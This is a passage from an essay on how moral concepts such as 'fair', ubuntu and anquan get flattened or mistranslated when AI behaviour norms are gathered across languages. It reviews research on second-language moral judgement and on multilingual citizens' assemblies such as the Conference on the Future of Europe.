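Alasdair MacIntyre's argument in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) is harder to answer. He holds that a language, as a particular community uses it, expresses that community's beliefs and loyalties. One of his examples is a city in the north of Ireland. Its Irish name, *Doire Columcille*, recalls the saint who founded a monastery there, and expresses one community's claim to have lived there since. "Londonderry" recalls the 17th-century settlers and their backers in London. Both names refer to the same city, but a translator who replaces one with the other also replaces one community's loyalties with the other's.

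MacIntyre has just explained the Irish name in English, but English can still be the problem, because explaining a word is different from using it. An English reader can learn why someone says *Doire Columcille* and still need to call the city something in the next sentence. The same is true of AI norms. A consultation may record a good explanation of what a participant meant, but the person drafting the rule still has to choose a word. If that word is "fairly", a model given only the rule won't have the explanation.

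MacIntyre adds that only someone who has learned both languages as a native would can tell what a translation has lost. He also thinks that the international English of educated cosmopolitans, which is no longer tied to any one community, encourages its users to believe that they can translate anything into it. If he is right, when a translated answer makes perfect sense to an English-speaking organiser, that is very little evidence that the translation has kept the original meaning.

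### The reply that everything is explainable

Donald Davidson thought that talk of radically different conceptual schemes made no sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he treats a difference between schemes as a failure of translation between languages and asks what such a failure could look like.

If we could not translate any of the noises that some beings make, we would have no good reason to think the noises were speech, let alone speech that expresses other concepts. If translation fails only in part, we can find the part where it fails only after translating a good deal, which requires assuming that the speakers mostly believe sensible, true things about what is in front of them. Davidson calls this assumption charity. It leaves us with a large shared background, and when the speakers say something odd against it, we can attribute the oddity to an unusual concept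 or to an unusual belief, with nothing to force us to choose one over the other. Davidson also observes that Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that the Hopi language could not be matched with English, used English to report what Hopi sentences mean.

Against the claim that English speakers can't grasp some foreign moral concept, this is a strong argument. Anyone who makes the claim and gives an example has explained the example to somebody. (A person could insist that the explanation leaves out the essential part, but then it would be hard to say how they knew.)

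Davidson's argument doesn't count against the claim that English has no word for something, and he didn't intend it to. His interpreter also has unlimited patience and can keep asking questions, which nobody has time to do on a platform that translates within seconds.

Charitable interpretation may even add to the problem. Take the participant who says that equal tutoring time would be *ta* but not *mo*. A translator who has always thought of fairness as equality could think she is confused and change her sentence into one the translator finds sensible, which would remove her objection. Davidson's point that belief and meaning are hard to separate applies here too. When the participant rejects equal time, a reader who sees only "fair" can't tell whether she means something else by the word or disagrees about what fairness requires. Someone would have to ask her about a few cases to find out.

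Speakers can also borrow words. Thompson and colleagues point out that people tend to borrow words for things they lack, because such words have no translation. German speakers borrowed *fair* from English, and English speakers could borrow *mo*. Borrowing a word doesn't guarantee that people will understand its original meaning, and whether borrowing works in a consultation is a practical question. But if speakers can borrow words whenever they need them, their language can hardly be closed to new concepts in principle.

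None of these arguments identifies a moral concept that a patient writer could not explain to English speakers. They do give good reasons to expect frequent errors in short translations, which consultations use in large numbers.

### Ubuntu and "humanity"

*Ubuntu* is a word in Zulu, Xhosa and related languages of southern Africa, often translated as "humanity" or "humaneness". Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, wrote in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999) that it is very difficult to put into a Western language. He then explained in English that a person with ubuntu is generous and hospitable and knows that her own humanity is bound up with other people's. In his account, when someone humiliates or injures another, everyone is diminished, and the community should try to repair the relationship.

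Suppose a group proposes this norm: "When a user is in conflict with someone, the assistant's advice should show ubuntu." A shopkeeper tells the assistant that her nephew has been stealing from the till. She wants a letter that dismisses him and asks him to stay away from the family. The assistant writes a courteous letter that spares his feelings and offers him a month's pay.

The assistant meets a norm of "humanity" because the letter treats the nephew humanely, but it fails a norm of "ubuntu" in Tutu's sense because it never raised the possibility that the nephew might repay the money and come back. One English sentence would restore the missing requirement, for example "advice should be humane and should look for ways to repair the relationship". Another Zulu speaker might judge the letter less severely, since people argue about ubuntu much as English speakers argue about fairness.

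"Humanity" has several meanings in English, which makes flattening more likely. Wing-tsit Chan's *A Source Book in Chinese Philosophy* (1963) uses it to translate *ren*, the Confucian virtue that begins with love for one's own parents and extends outwards. A participant in Durban who wrote *ubuntu* and one in Nanjing who wrote *ren* could each read that the other had proposed "humanity" and vote for it, even though they might disagree about how much it should matter that the nephew is family. An English reader, used to hearing that AI should "benefit humanity", might think that both meant the human race.

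South African lawyers have often left the word ubuntu untranslated when writing in English. The English text of the country's 1993 interim constitution refers to a need for ubuntu, and when the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, several judges discussed the idea in judgments written in English. One of them, Yvonne Mokgoro, gave "humaneness" as the general translation, then explained the concept at greater length.

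### Fair prices in French

The word "fair" causes problems when a norm is translated from English. One example is the rule "An AI sales agent must charge fair prices." An online shop's agent sells a lamp worth about €10. It guesses from each customer's browsing how much they would pay, without telling anyone, and charges one person €9 and another €11.

By Wierzbicka's analysis this is unfair. She says that a fair price implies a buyer and a seller who accept the same constant, known rules, and the person who paid €11 had no idea what the rules were. (She adds that nobody would make this complaint about a vendor in a Moroccan market, who can quote each buyer a different price, because the assumptions behind "fair" don't apply there.)

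A French translator has several options, including *prix raisonnable*. Wierzbicka reports that a standard French-English dictionary glosses *raisonnable* as "reasonable, fair" for prices, and argues that the French phrase means a price someone could give reasons for. Both €9 and €11 easily meet that standard for a €10 lamp. *Juste prix*, also the French title of the game show *The Price Is Right*, means the price that matches what a thing is worth. By that standard too, both customers paid about the right price. The translator could also use *prix équitable*, but French speakers call fair trade *commerce équitable*, so this phrase may lead them to ask what the lamp's maker earned, which the English norm didn't address.

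So a French participant could approve of the agent, or ask for wage figures, without answering the English question. Yet she would be familiar with the objection itself. French speakers have a disapproving expression for prices that depend on who is asking, *à la tête du client*, roughly "according to the customer's face". If the organisers had left out the adjective and described what the agent did, she could have answered at once.

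"Reasonable", which appears almost as often as "fair" in English rules, is also hard to translate. Fletcher, again as quoted by Wierzbicka, wrote in 1996 that English-speaking lawyers rely on reasonable care, reasonable force and reasonable risk, while the French civil code then used *raisonnable* only once. French lawyers use a different term in each context instead. A translator of a norm requiring a model to "take reasonable care" would have to decide which context the model is in.

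### *Anquan*, safety and security

Chinese *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists usually separate. AI safety is about harm that a system might cause, through accident or misuse, and AI security is about attacks on the system itself, such as the theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy). Chinese speakers can make the same distinction by saying a little more, but when they don't, an English translator has to make it.

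Translators have not chosen consistently between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese white paper uses "security issues" in a passage that mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, where an English writer would almost certainly have written "safety". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a draft national standard as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET says the standard is mainly about content to which the Communist Party objects. The Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translated it as "cybersecurity" in one place and "safety" in the other.

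The Party's own translators also vary the English word for *anquan* by context. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) examines a major policy document of July 2024 that calls for an oversight system for AI *anquan*. Within a few lines, the Chinese text uses *anquan* for food and drugs, biology, computer networks and AI. The official English version has food and drug safety, "biosafety and biosecurity", cybersecurity, and the "safety" of artificial intelligence. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the sense is unclear.

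A norm might read "Nobody may release a model that has not passed an *anquan* assessment." Suppose a developer has a model that refuses to help with weapons and shuts down when told to, and its weights are well guarded. When asked about Taiwan, the model explains how the island became a democracy. If *anquan* is translated as "safety" or "security" in the senses above, the developer can release the model. Under Chinese rules for generative AI, the model would probably fail the assessment. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reports on standards published that March. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. In one set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, Taiwan's democratisation counts as undermining national unity.

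The ambiguity of *anquan* explains only part of this. The word doesn't refer to Taiwan. A government decided what the assessment should cover. Governments also make such decisions in English, where people use "AI safety" both for preventing human extinction and for keeping chatbots polite. The ambiguity makes it easier for a foreign reader to miss the government's decision.

### Misunderstandings between Chinese and Western writers

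China Media Project thinks readers misunderstood a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The English version translated the term as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, took the pledge as evidence of a surprising consensus between Chinese and international developers on safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". China Media Project replies that 10 of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards with the 2,000 questions, so these are probably a better guide to what the companies meant.

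It also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two recommended none and praised the government's work. The third named some programmes but also promoted official ones. This very small test shows how the models behave, not what the pledge's signatories had in mind. CSET's *Translation Snapshot*, which covers standards up to December 2025, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow them.

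Some Western readers knew that *anquan* was ambiguous. Sheehan had explained the ambiguity months before the pledge, and he uses context to resolve it. In the 2024 policy document, AI comes straight after food, drugs, biology and computer networks in a part about public safety, and the Party deals with AI-generated content elsewhere, so he concludes that *anquan* there refers to large-scale dangers to the public. Earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms require a "safety/security evaluation", and he concludes that the aims there included stopping politically sensitive content. He and China Media Project could both be right about different documents.

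Names of institutions can also change in translation. The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In Chinese, it is called a research network for AI "development and *anquan*". The English name reverses that order, possibly because it sounds more natural, but the reversal also puts "safety", the word foreign safety institutes were looking for, first.

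Other phrases cause the same trouble even though they have direct equivalents in both languages. Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must stay under "human control", which is also what many Western safety researchers want. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, the American policy group SCSP (2026) asks whose control he means, a question that arises in Chinese as much as in English. SCSP thinks the Party's immediate concern is its own control over information and social order, although some Chinese researchers do work on models that escape control.

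ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, argue that distrust between East Asia and the West owes more to misunderstanding, and less to real disagreement about values, than people suppose. Among other steps, they recommend translating key documents. But in the dispute over the pledge, if China Media Project is right, misunderstanding created trust, and a better translation would have reduced it. Chan (2026), in the opinion piece *China is scared of AI*, also finds real differences beyond vocabulary. He writes that Chinese policymakers worry more about political and social risks, and that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their own concerns. He still sees room to cooperate on cyberattacks and runaway systems. Clearer wording could at least help the two sides find out which concerns they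 share.

Moral concepts can also be hard to translate between languages other than English. Reset DOC's *Chinese-English Communication Risks* describes an interpreter working into Spanish who hesitated over whether to translate the Chinese political keyword *wenming* as *civilización* or *civismo* (civic-mindedness). He had to decide in a moment, and his listeners heard only the word he picked.

### Measuring how well words match

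Arguments about untranslatable terms rely heavily on examples picked because they are hard to translate. Thompson and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages from 10 language families. Their word lists came from a dictionary database for Northern Eurasia.

They measured meaning by context. Software went through each language's Wikipedia and gave every word an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. To compare "beautiful" with French *beau*, the researchers found the English words closest to "beautiful" (up to 100 of them) and checked how close the French translations of those words were to *beau*. "Colourful" scored 0.55 for closeness to "beautiful", but *multicolore* scored only 0.22 for closeness to *beau*. They calculated the correlation *r* between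 the two lists of scores, repeated the procedure starting from French, and took the average:

*a* = ½ (*r*(English→French) + *r*(French→English)).

An *a* of 1 would mean that the two words relate to their neighbours in exactly the same pattern, and an *a* of 0 would mean that the patterns are unrelated.

Numbers, words for time and close family terms matched best, with typical scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32, "move" 0.14 and "feather" 0.12. Comparing English with itself, using two different collections of text, gave an average of only 0.53, so "dog" matched fairly well but "feather" did not.

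The scores give some information about translation, but little about any single word. They correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar the two words were in each of 201 Dutch-English translation pairs, and at 0.60 once the researchers averaged the words by topic. Words matched better between languages whose speakers have more similar cultures, even after the researchers allowed for geographic distance and shared linguistic history.

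The study offers only indirect evidence about moral vocabulary. The topics it discusses include emotions, cognition, and social and political relations, but not morality as such. It deliberately used words that are highly translatable in principle, which would have excluded *ubuntu* even if the database had covered southern Africa. If ordinary words like "move" match this loosely, there is no obvious reason to expect "dignity" to match more closely.

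A high similarity score would also not rule out flattening. *Ta* and *mo* would probably appear near the same words, such as "share", "children" and "deserve", because people would use both in arguments about dividing things. Their embeddings could therefore be almost identical even though they support opposite verdicts. A low score might reflect only differences in what Wikipedia's editors in each language like to write about.

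Researchers disagree about whether abstract words, which include most moral ones, match less well across languages than concrete words. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship. Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, compared 35 languages and found that abstract meanings vary more than concrete ones. They also analysed English-test essays by 38,500 non-native speakers whose first languages were the same 35, and found the same broad pattern of variation as in the native-language texts. Exam essays are a poor guide to moral argument, and people from different countries may have learned from different textbooks. But if writers carry some associations from their first language into English, two participants in an English-only consultation could use "fair" to mean slightly different things.

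## Do people judge differently in a second language?

People may judge the same briefing differently in a second language than in their first. Psychologists have measured this difference and call it the foreign-language effect. It is separate from flattening, because it can occur even when the English wording keeps every distinction and the reader understands them all. It could affect anyone who takes part in English without having grown up with it, such as many of the people in OpenAI's ranking study, or a Swahili speaker who picks English in the Global Dialogues.

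### The footbridge and the switch

Most of the evidence comes from two imaginary cases in which a runaway train is about to kill five people. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. In the switch dilemma, you can divert the train to another track, where it kills one man. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", because it produces the better total outcome, and the refusal "deontological", because it respects a rule against killing. (These are labels for answers. Someone who pushes the man need not hold any philosophical theory.)

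Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, gave the footbridge dilemma to 317 people in four countries and randomly assigned each to read it in their first or second language. Of those who read it in their first language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in their second. In another experiment with 725 students, the figures were 18% and 44%.

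| Experiment | First language | Second language | People | Would push, first language | Would push, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| 1 | English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| 1 | English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| 1 | Spanish or English | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| 2 | Spanish | English | 397 | 19% | 47% |
| 2 | English | Spanish | 328 | 18% | 40% |

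There were so few Hebrew learners that a handful of answers produced their very large gap. Without these learners, the first experiment's figures are 21% and 31%. In the larger experiment, everyone in a classroom used the same language. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so the 725 participants provide less information than 725 people assigned a language individually.

But the larger experiment rules out a bad translation as the cause. If the English version had simply made pushing sound more acceptable, native English speakers would have chosen to push more often in English than in Spanish, but they chose it less often. Given the same English text, 18% of people who grew up with English chose to push, compared with 47% of people who learned it later. This also counts against the idea that people adopt a culture's morals when they use its language.

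Could the students have been guessing? If a share *r* of people answer at random, and a share *p* would choose the sacrifice when they think about it properly, the share who choose it is

*S* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *r*/2.

About 81% of the students would have had to guess to raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%. That much guessing would also have cut the share who pulled the switch from 81% to about 56%. But 80% pulled it in their second language, so guessing can't explain much of the result.

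### How large is the effect?

Later research suggests that the effect is smaller than it appeared among the 725 students. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 46 samples with 9,672 people. The two language groups differed by 0.23 standard deviations overall (*g* = 0.23), and by 0.32 for "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, where you harm someone directly. By a standard conversion, a difference of 0.32 would raise the share who push from 20% to about 31%, close to the first experiment's result. The second experiment's gap corresponds to a *g* of about 0.7.

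Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas like the switch (0.11) or for stories about everyday moral conduct (0.12). They did find a reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas in studies that let people answer on a scale instead of yes or no (0.27).

Estimates of the average effect differ. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a pooled effect that is below the conventional threshold for "small" even in personal dilemmas.

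The effect seems to depend on how well people know the language. In the experiment with 725 students, a second language added 32 points among those who rated their own skills below average and 20 points among the rest. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, likewise found fewer utilitarian choices among more proficient speakers when they pooled studies. Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 57 studies in *Bilinguals on the footbridge* and concluded that the effect appears in personal dilemmas at intermediate proficiency but is inconsistent at high proficiency. *Meanness trumps language*, a study of early bilinguals, found no effect. The odds of a utilitarian answer in one language were 0.96 times the odds in the other, where 1 would mean no difference.

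Using a second language daily may reduce its effect on moral judgement, somewhat as learning it early does. In *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement* (Nebrija, 2025), the linguists Irini Mavrou and Andreas Kyriakou describe their team's comparison of 141 Spanish speakers with 123 Greek speakers from Cyprus, all of whom also knew English. Language affected only the Spanish speakers' judgements. The researchers attribute this difference to Cypriots' constant use of English, for example in education and tourism.

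*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found that using a second language had no significant effect on people's choices. The team published its predictions and methods in advance, which prevented it from adjusting either to suit the results. It recruited Americans who had grown up speaking only English and were fluent in Spanish. In the first study, 150 people judged 24 dilemmas each, and the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 means no difference between languages. A second study, with 121 people and different dilemmas, also found no significant effect.

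This result is not conclusive. Hu and colleagues planned for a sample that could detect an odds ratio of 1.64, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. Participants also had to pass a comprehension quiz in their assigned language before starting. In the first study, 91 people finished in English and only 59 in Spanish, perhaps because people with weaker Spanish, who would be expected to show the largest effect, failed the quiz or gave up. Still, Hu and colleagues cite a growing number of null, mixed and reversed results, and suspect that journals have favoured positive ones. If they are right, the pooled averages are too high. There doesn't seem to be a large replication across many laboratories that could settle the question.

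### Weaker feelings, fainter norms or slower thinking

Costa and colleagues thought a second language weakens emotion. People mostly learn their first language at home with family and often learn a second in a classroom, so "push him to his death" may sound less horrible in the second. This explanation fits the contrast between the footbridge dilemma, which most people find upsetting to imagine, and the switch dilemma, which bothers them less.

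Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested this by measuring people's emotions as well as their judgements. Using a second language weakened emotion in both dilemmas but changed judgements only in the footbridge case. The drop in emotion also did not statistically explain the change in judgement. In further scenarios, they found that language affected judgements when the proposed action broke a social or moral norm. They suggest that people learn norms in their first language and recall them less easily in another.

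Evidence from Italy complicates both accounts. *Moral judgments in native regional and foreign languages* notes that Italians also favour the footbridge sacrifice more often in a regional language than in Italian. Venetian speakers, for example, learn the language in infancy, and Hu and colleagues report that they respond to it as emotionally as they do to Italian, so weaker emotion can't explain a difference there. The simple version of the norm account can't explain it either, since people surely learn many norms from parents who speak Venetian. Judgments may depend instead on where someone usually hears a language and which rules people enforce in it.

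A second language may also affect judgment by slowing people down and making them think. In the second study by Hu and colleagues, a first decision took an average of 32 seconds in Spanish and 20 in English. In their first study, people working in Spanish were also less confident and more likely to reverse their decision when asked again. Yet their choices were the same, so extra time doesn't automatically produce utilitarian answers. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* views the extra effort less favorably, and argues that the language people are using changes which reasons and norms come readily to mind.

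### Separating two moral tendencies

A yes or no answer to the footbridge dilemma can't show whether someone cares less about the man or more about the five. Process dissociation is a method for telling these apart. Researchers add "congruent" dilemmas, such as killing one person to spare five others a minor injury, in which aversion to killing and concern for the best outcome both lead to refusing. In the ordinary, "incongruent" dilemmas, the two conflict.

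Write *U* for the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and *D* for the probability that, when it doesn't, a rule against harm does. In a congruent dilemma either one produces a no. In an incongruent dilemma only the rule does. So

*P*(no, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

*P*(no, incongruent) = (1 − *U*)*D*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*.

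Suppose people refuse 90% of congruent sacrifices and 60% of incongruent ones in their first language, so *U* is 0.30 and *D* is about 0.86. If they refuse 80% and 60% in their second language, *U* falls to 0.20 and *D* to 0.75. Both tendencies are weaker in the second language, but anyone who looked only at the incongruent dilemmas would see the same 60% refusal rate and conclude that language made no difference.

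In *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) think a second language weakens both the rule against harm and concern for outcomes, and they cite several process-dissociation studies as evidence. In their illustration of a direct dilemma, the rule starts with a strength of 10 and concern for outcomes starts at 8. If a second language reduces each by a quarter, they drop to 7.5 and 6. The rule's lead shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, so a few more people choose to push. In an indirect dilemma, both start at 8 and drop to 6, so the balance stays the same.

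This would explain why large and varied sets of dilemmas often show no overall effect. But random answering would also lower both measures. If a quarter of the people in the example above guessed in their second language, they would refuse 80% of congruent sacrifices and 57.5% of incongruent ones, so *U* would be about 0.23 and *D* about 0.74. A real weakening of both tendencies would give almost the same result, so studies of this kind need good checks that people understood the text. Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023) used the method with Russian speakers of English in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* and concluded that both proficiency and comprehension matter. Hu and colleagues screened for comprehension and found no significant effect of language on either *U* or *D*, although people whose Spanish lagged further behind their English had lower *D* scores.

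Bialek and colleagues' experiment doesn't show the pattern in their illustration. They asked 103 Chagga speakers in Tanzania to judge a man who had sacrificed one villager to save five people from a wildebeest stampede. People who heard the story in Swahili, their second language, rated him about one point more moral on a ten-point scale, and the difference was no clearer for direct harm than for indirect harm. One interpreter wrote both versions, and nobody checked them independently. Since no native Swahili speakers took part, slightly kinder wording in the Swahili version could have produced the same gap.

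### From trains to AI norms

People in these experiments answered alone, as they did in OpenAI's study, but the questions were on a different subject. Few questions about how a chatbot should behave involve killing anyone, and the weak result for everyday moral stories suggests that most answers about tone, balance or accuracy would be much the same in either language.

Language is more likely to affect answers to questions that set a firm rule against a good outcome. The Nebrija researchers gave two realistic dilemmas to 160 Spanish speakers who knew English. Language affected their decisions about whether to tell the police about a best friend's crime, but not about whether to confess an affair to a partner. Asking whether an AI assistant should report a user who admits to a crime is similar to the first dilemma.

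Value-laden terms may also lose some of their force in a second language. In another of the team's studies, people gave more deontological answers when the question used "kill" instead of "push", but only in their first language. If a consultation asks whether an assistant may "deceive" a user for the user's own good, a native English speaker could recoil from the word, while someone who learned it at school could know exactly what it means but mind it less. This can happen without any mistranslation, because "deceive" is a thick term in Williams's sense, one that both describes and evaluates, and the second reader can understand the description fully while feeling less of the evaluation.

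Answering in a second language could probably mislead people most in comparisons between countries. If Americans answer a footbridge-like question in their first language and Chileans answer it in their second, an effect of average size could make the Chileans look 11 points more willing to break the rule, even if the two groups would agree when each used its own language. Bialek and colleagues give a similar warning about research that tries to find moral codes acceptable to everyone. The error is smaller in a combined total, which would move by about 7 points if 60% of participants used a second language.

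Choosing only fluent speakers should reduce the effect, but it also excludes more people. Letting everyone read and write in their first language avoids the effect but requires translation.

First-language answers may not be the right ones to collect. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that using a second language sometimes reduces emotional biases and sometimes makes people less sensitive to social norms, with worse results. The Nebrija team also found that 52 Greek speakers were more willing to discuss taboo subjects such as infidelity in Spanish, their second language. That might help a group that has to discuss sexual content, one of the subjects on which OpenAI's participants disagreed most with its Model Spec. But if participants overlook a norm because they are reading in English, a consultation meant to record what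 they value will miss it.

### Does the effect survive a discussion?

Deliberation could shrink the effect, because another participant may mention the norm that a second-language reader has forgotten. It could also spread the effect, because everyone else, including native speakers, would hear the second-language speakers' reasons, which may be less emotional. When the Nebrija team asked 204 Spanish speakers to justify their footbridge decisions, those writing in Spanish used more emotional words, with reasons like "I can't kill a person", than those writing in English, who gave reasons such as "allowing mass death to occur is impermissible".

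No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned groups to discuss an issue in a first or second language and then compared their judgements. The closest research is on bargaining. *Linguistics of the heart and mind* (2024) reports three studies of how using a native or foreign language affects negotiation, and its subtitle describes negotiating in one's native language as "comfortable but not efficient". These findings may not apply to deliberation on norms, because negotiators want a good deal, while people deliberating on a norm are supposed to work out what is right.

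*Sentiment and subjectivity in Swiss political debates* (2025) comes closer to political discussion. It examines what 10 Swiss politicians said in French and in German, and is by its own account the first quantitative test of the effect in this setting. But the researchers could not control the topics, opponents or audiences, any of which might change how a politician talks.

A direct test would need to randomly assign bilingual participants a language for the discussion and, separately, one for the final questionnaire. If only the questionnaire's language affected answers, organisers could hold the discussion in English and then poll people in their first languages. That wouldn't be enough if the discussion's language mattered. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 31%, researchers would need about 240 people per language even if everyone answered alone, and more in groups,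 because members influence one another. Meta's 2023 forum, with 1,545 participants, was big enough for such an experiment.

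## What happens in citizens' assemblies held in several languages?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but researchers have followed several citizens' assemblies that worked in more than one language. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. The assemblies described here dealt with subjects like climate policy and the rule of law. None was about AI, but their members had to argue about values with people whose words they often couldn't understand directly.

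### Tomorrow's Europe and Europolis

Tomorrow's Europe, held in Brussels in 2007 with 362 participants, was the first Deliberative Poll to cover the whole European Union. Europolis followed in 2009 with 348 participants. In both, people who spoke different languages talked to one another through simultaneous interpreters.

In *Towards Multilingual Deliberative Democracy*, Verhasselt (2024) counts both events as successful debates across languages. Participants at Europolis were reminded to speak slowly so that others could follow. She cites a 2011 working paper by Fiket, Olsen and Trenz, who suggest that having to listen harder may have improved the discussion. That is plausible, but good briefing material and trained moderators could have had the same effect. Her other sources for the favourable verdict include James Fishkin, who devised Deliberative Polling.

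Political scientists often grade such discussions with the Discourse Quality Index. Coders score each speech, for example on whether the speaker gives reasons and respects other people's arguments. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues applied an updated version of the index to Europolis. They found that some participants did well on every standard, and that people changed their opinions more often when speakers justified their claims. Working-class participants were less likely to reach a high standard.

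These scores are hard to interpret when a speech has passed through an interpreter. In her dissertation, *Deliberative Democracy Amidst the Tower of Babel*, Verhasselt (2025) objects that the index does not account for translation and favours cultures that argue in a linear, explicit way. If an interpreter rendered both *ta* (equal shares) and *mo* (shares according to need) as "fair", a coder working from the English might mark an argument down as contradictory when it was clear in the original.

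Comparing mixed-language groups with groups that share a language can help show what interpretation does, and researchers in Belgium have done this with French and Dutch speakers. Verhasselt reports that participants sometimes rated mixed-language discussions above single-language ones. She also cites research that concluded from the G1000, a large Belgian citizens' assembly, that people from different language groups could discuss issues respectfully and rationally with simultaneous interpretation. But deliberating in two languages that many Belgians learn at school is much easier than deliberating in two dozen.

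In the European Citizens' Consultations, also held in 2009, each member state held its own discussions in its official language, much as countries did in Meta's later forums. The organisers then chose 150 of the participants for a European summit held in English. They selected people for their English, which excluded those who wanted to go but didn't speak it well. According to Verhasselt, a good deal of information was also lost between the national meetings and the summit.

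### The Conference on the Future of Europe

The EU's institutions ran the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022. Anyone could post ideas on its website in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and software translated them for other readers. Separately, four panels of about 200 randomly selected citizens each met in person and online, with interpreters from the European Parliament.

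*Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025) is the work of a single observer, who attended the plenaries and five of the small groups of the panel on democracy, values and security. The study also draws on the website, but its evidence about translation comes from the panel, so it can't show how well people understood one another on the website.

Each small group had 15 members and no more than five languages. Moderators told people to speak their own language, and asked some German speakers to switch back when they changed to English. Everyone had to stay seated with a headset and a microphone. Facilitators could spend half an hour fixing technical problems before a discussion began. In one group, a 77-year-old Hungarian man was isolated when he couldn't get the interpretation. He sometimes started chatting directly with someone of another nationality, until a facilitator told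 him to answer on his own.

There were no interpreters at coffee or dinner, so people mostly gathered with others who spoke their language. Only those who spoke several languages moved easily between the groups. This probably affected who had influence as well as who became friends, because members could exchange arguments over dinner without the whole group listening.

Interpreters also changed how people sounded, because they speak in an even voice that partly hides the speaker's anger or sarcasm. The observer calls this "flattening", meaning a loss of tone, not of a distinction. The even voice may have made the discussion more equal, since forceful speakers lost some of their advantage. It is still a loss for moral arguments, because listeners can recognize from a speaker's anger that they are hearing about a wrong and not an inconvenience.

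### How "equality" became "emancipation"

Human interpreters translated the panel's speech, but software translated much of its writing. Each small group developed its proposals in an Excel spreadsheet, and Google Translate translated every entry into the group's other languages.

In one group, a French speaker used the word *égalité* (equality). A Romanian moderator heard it through an interpreter and typed the proposal in Romanian. Google then translated the Romanian into French, rendering the word as *émancipation*. The interpreter, the moderator or the software could have introduced the change. The speaker's words may also have passed through English, since interpreters working with less common languages often translate through an intermediate language.

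The spreadsheet had produced a back-translation by accident, which worked as a check because the speaker's language was one of the five on the screen. Someone reading in another language would have seen a sensible proposal about emancipation and had no reason to doubt it.

Strictly speaking, this is a mistranslation rather than flattening, because it didn't merge two concepts. It still matters for a consultation on values, because a proposal to emancipate people would misrepresent someone who wants equal treatment for people who are already free.

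In the same group, Swedish members relied on the concept of the welfare state in their arguments, but Romanian members understood it very differently, which led to a series of misunderstandings. A better translation might not have helped, because the two countries have had different experiences of what a state provides. But the misunderstandings were at least visible, which gave members a chance to explain what they meant.

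### English as the working text

All 24 languages were officially equal in the Conference's panels, but English had a special role in the writing. One facilitator told a group, "if it's good in English, then it should be satisfactory". Some facilitators encouraged volunteers to write explanations of their proposals directly in English. The observer also cites Alvaro Oleart's finding that the official version of the final recommendations was first drafted in English, and that this favoured members comfortable with the language.

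A member could therefore speak Hungarian throughout the discussion and still have little control over the English wording that resulted. Good interpretation lets people take part in the debate, but a member who can't judge the English draft must trust others to have kept her meaning.

The EU has since held more citizens' panels, including one in late 2025 on fairness between generations, which Pope (2026) describes in *Do Multilingual Citizens' Assemblies Work?* It had 150 members and interpretation in 24 languages. Members worked in 12 small groups, each with three or four languages and the same dozen or so people throughout, which made interpretation manageable but meant that people heard fewer opposing views. All the groups worked on one text, usually in English. Software instantly translated it into four other widely spoken languages, and interpreters provided the remaining languages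 through headphones.

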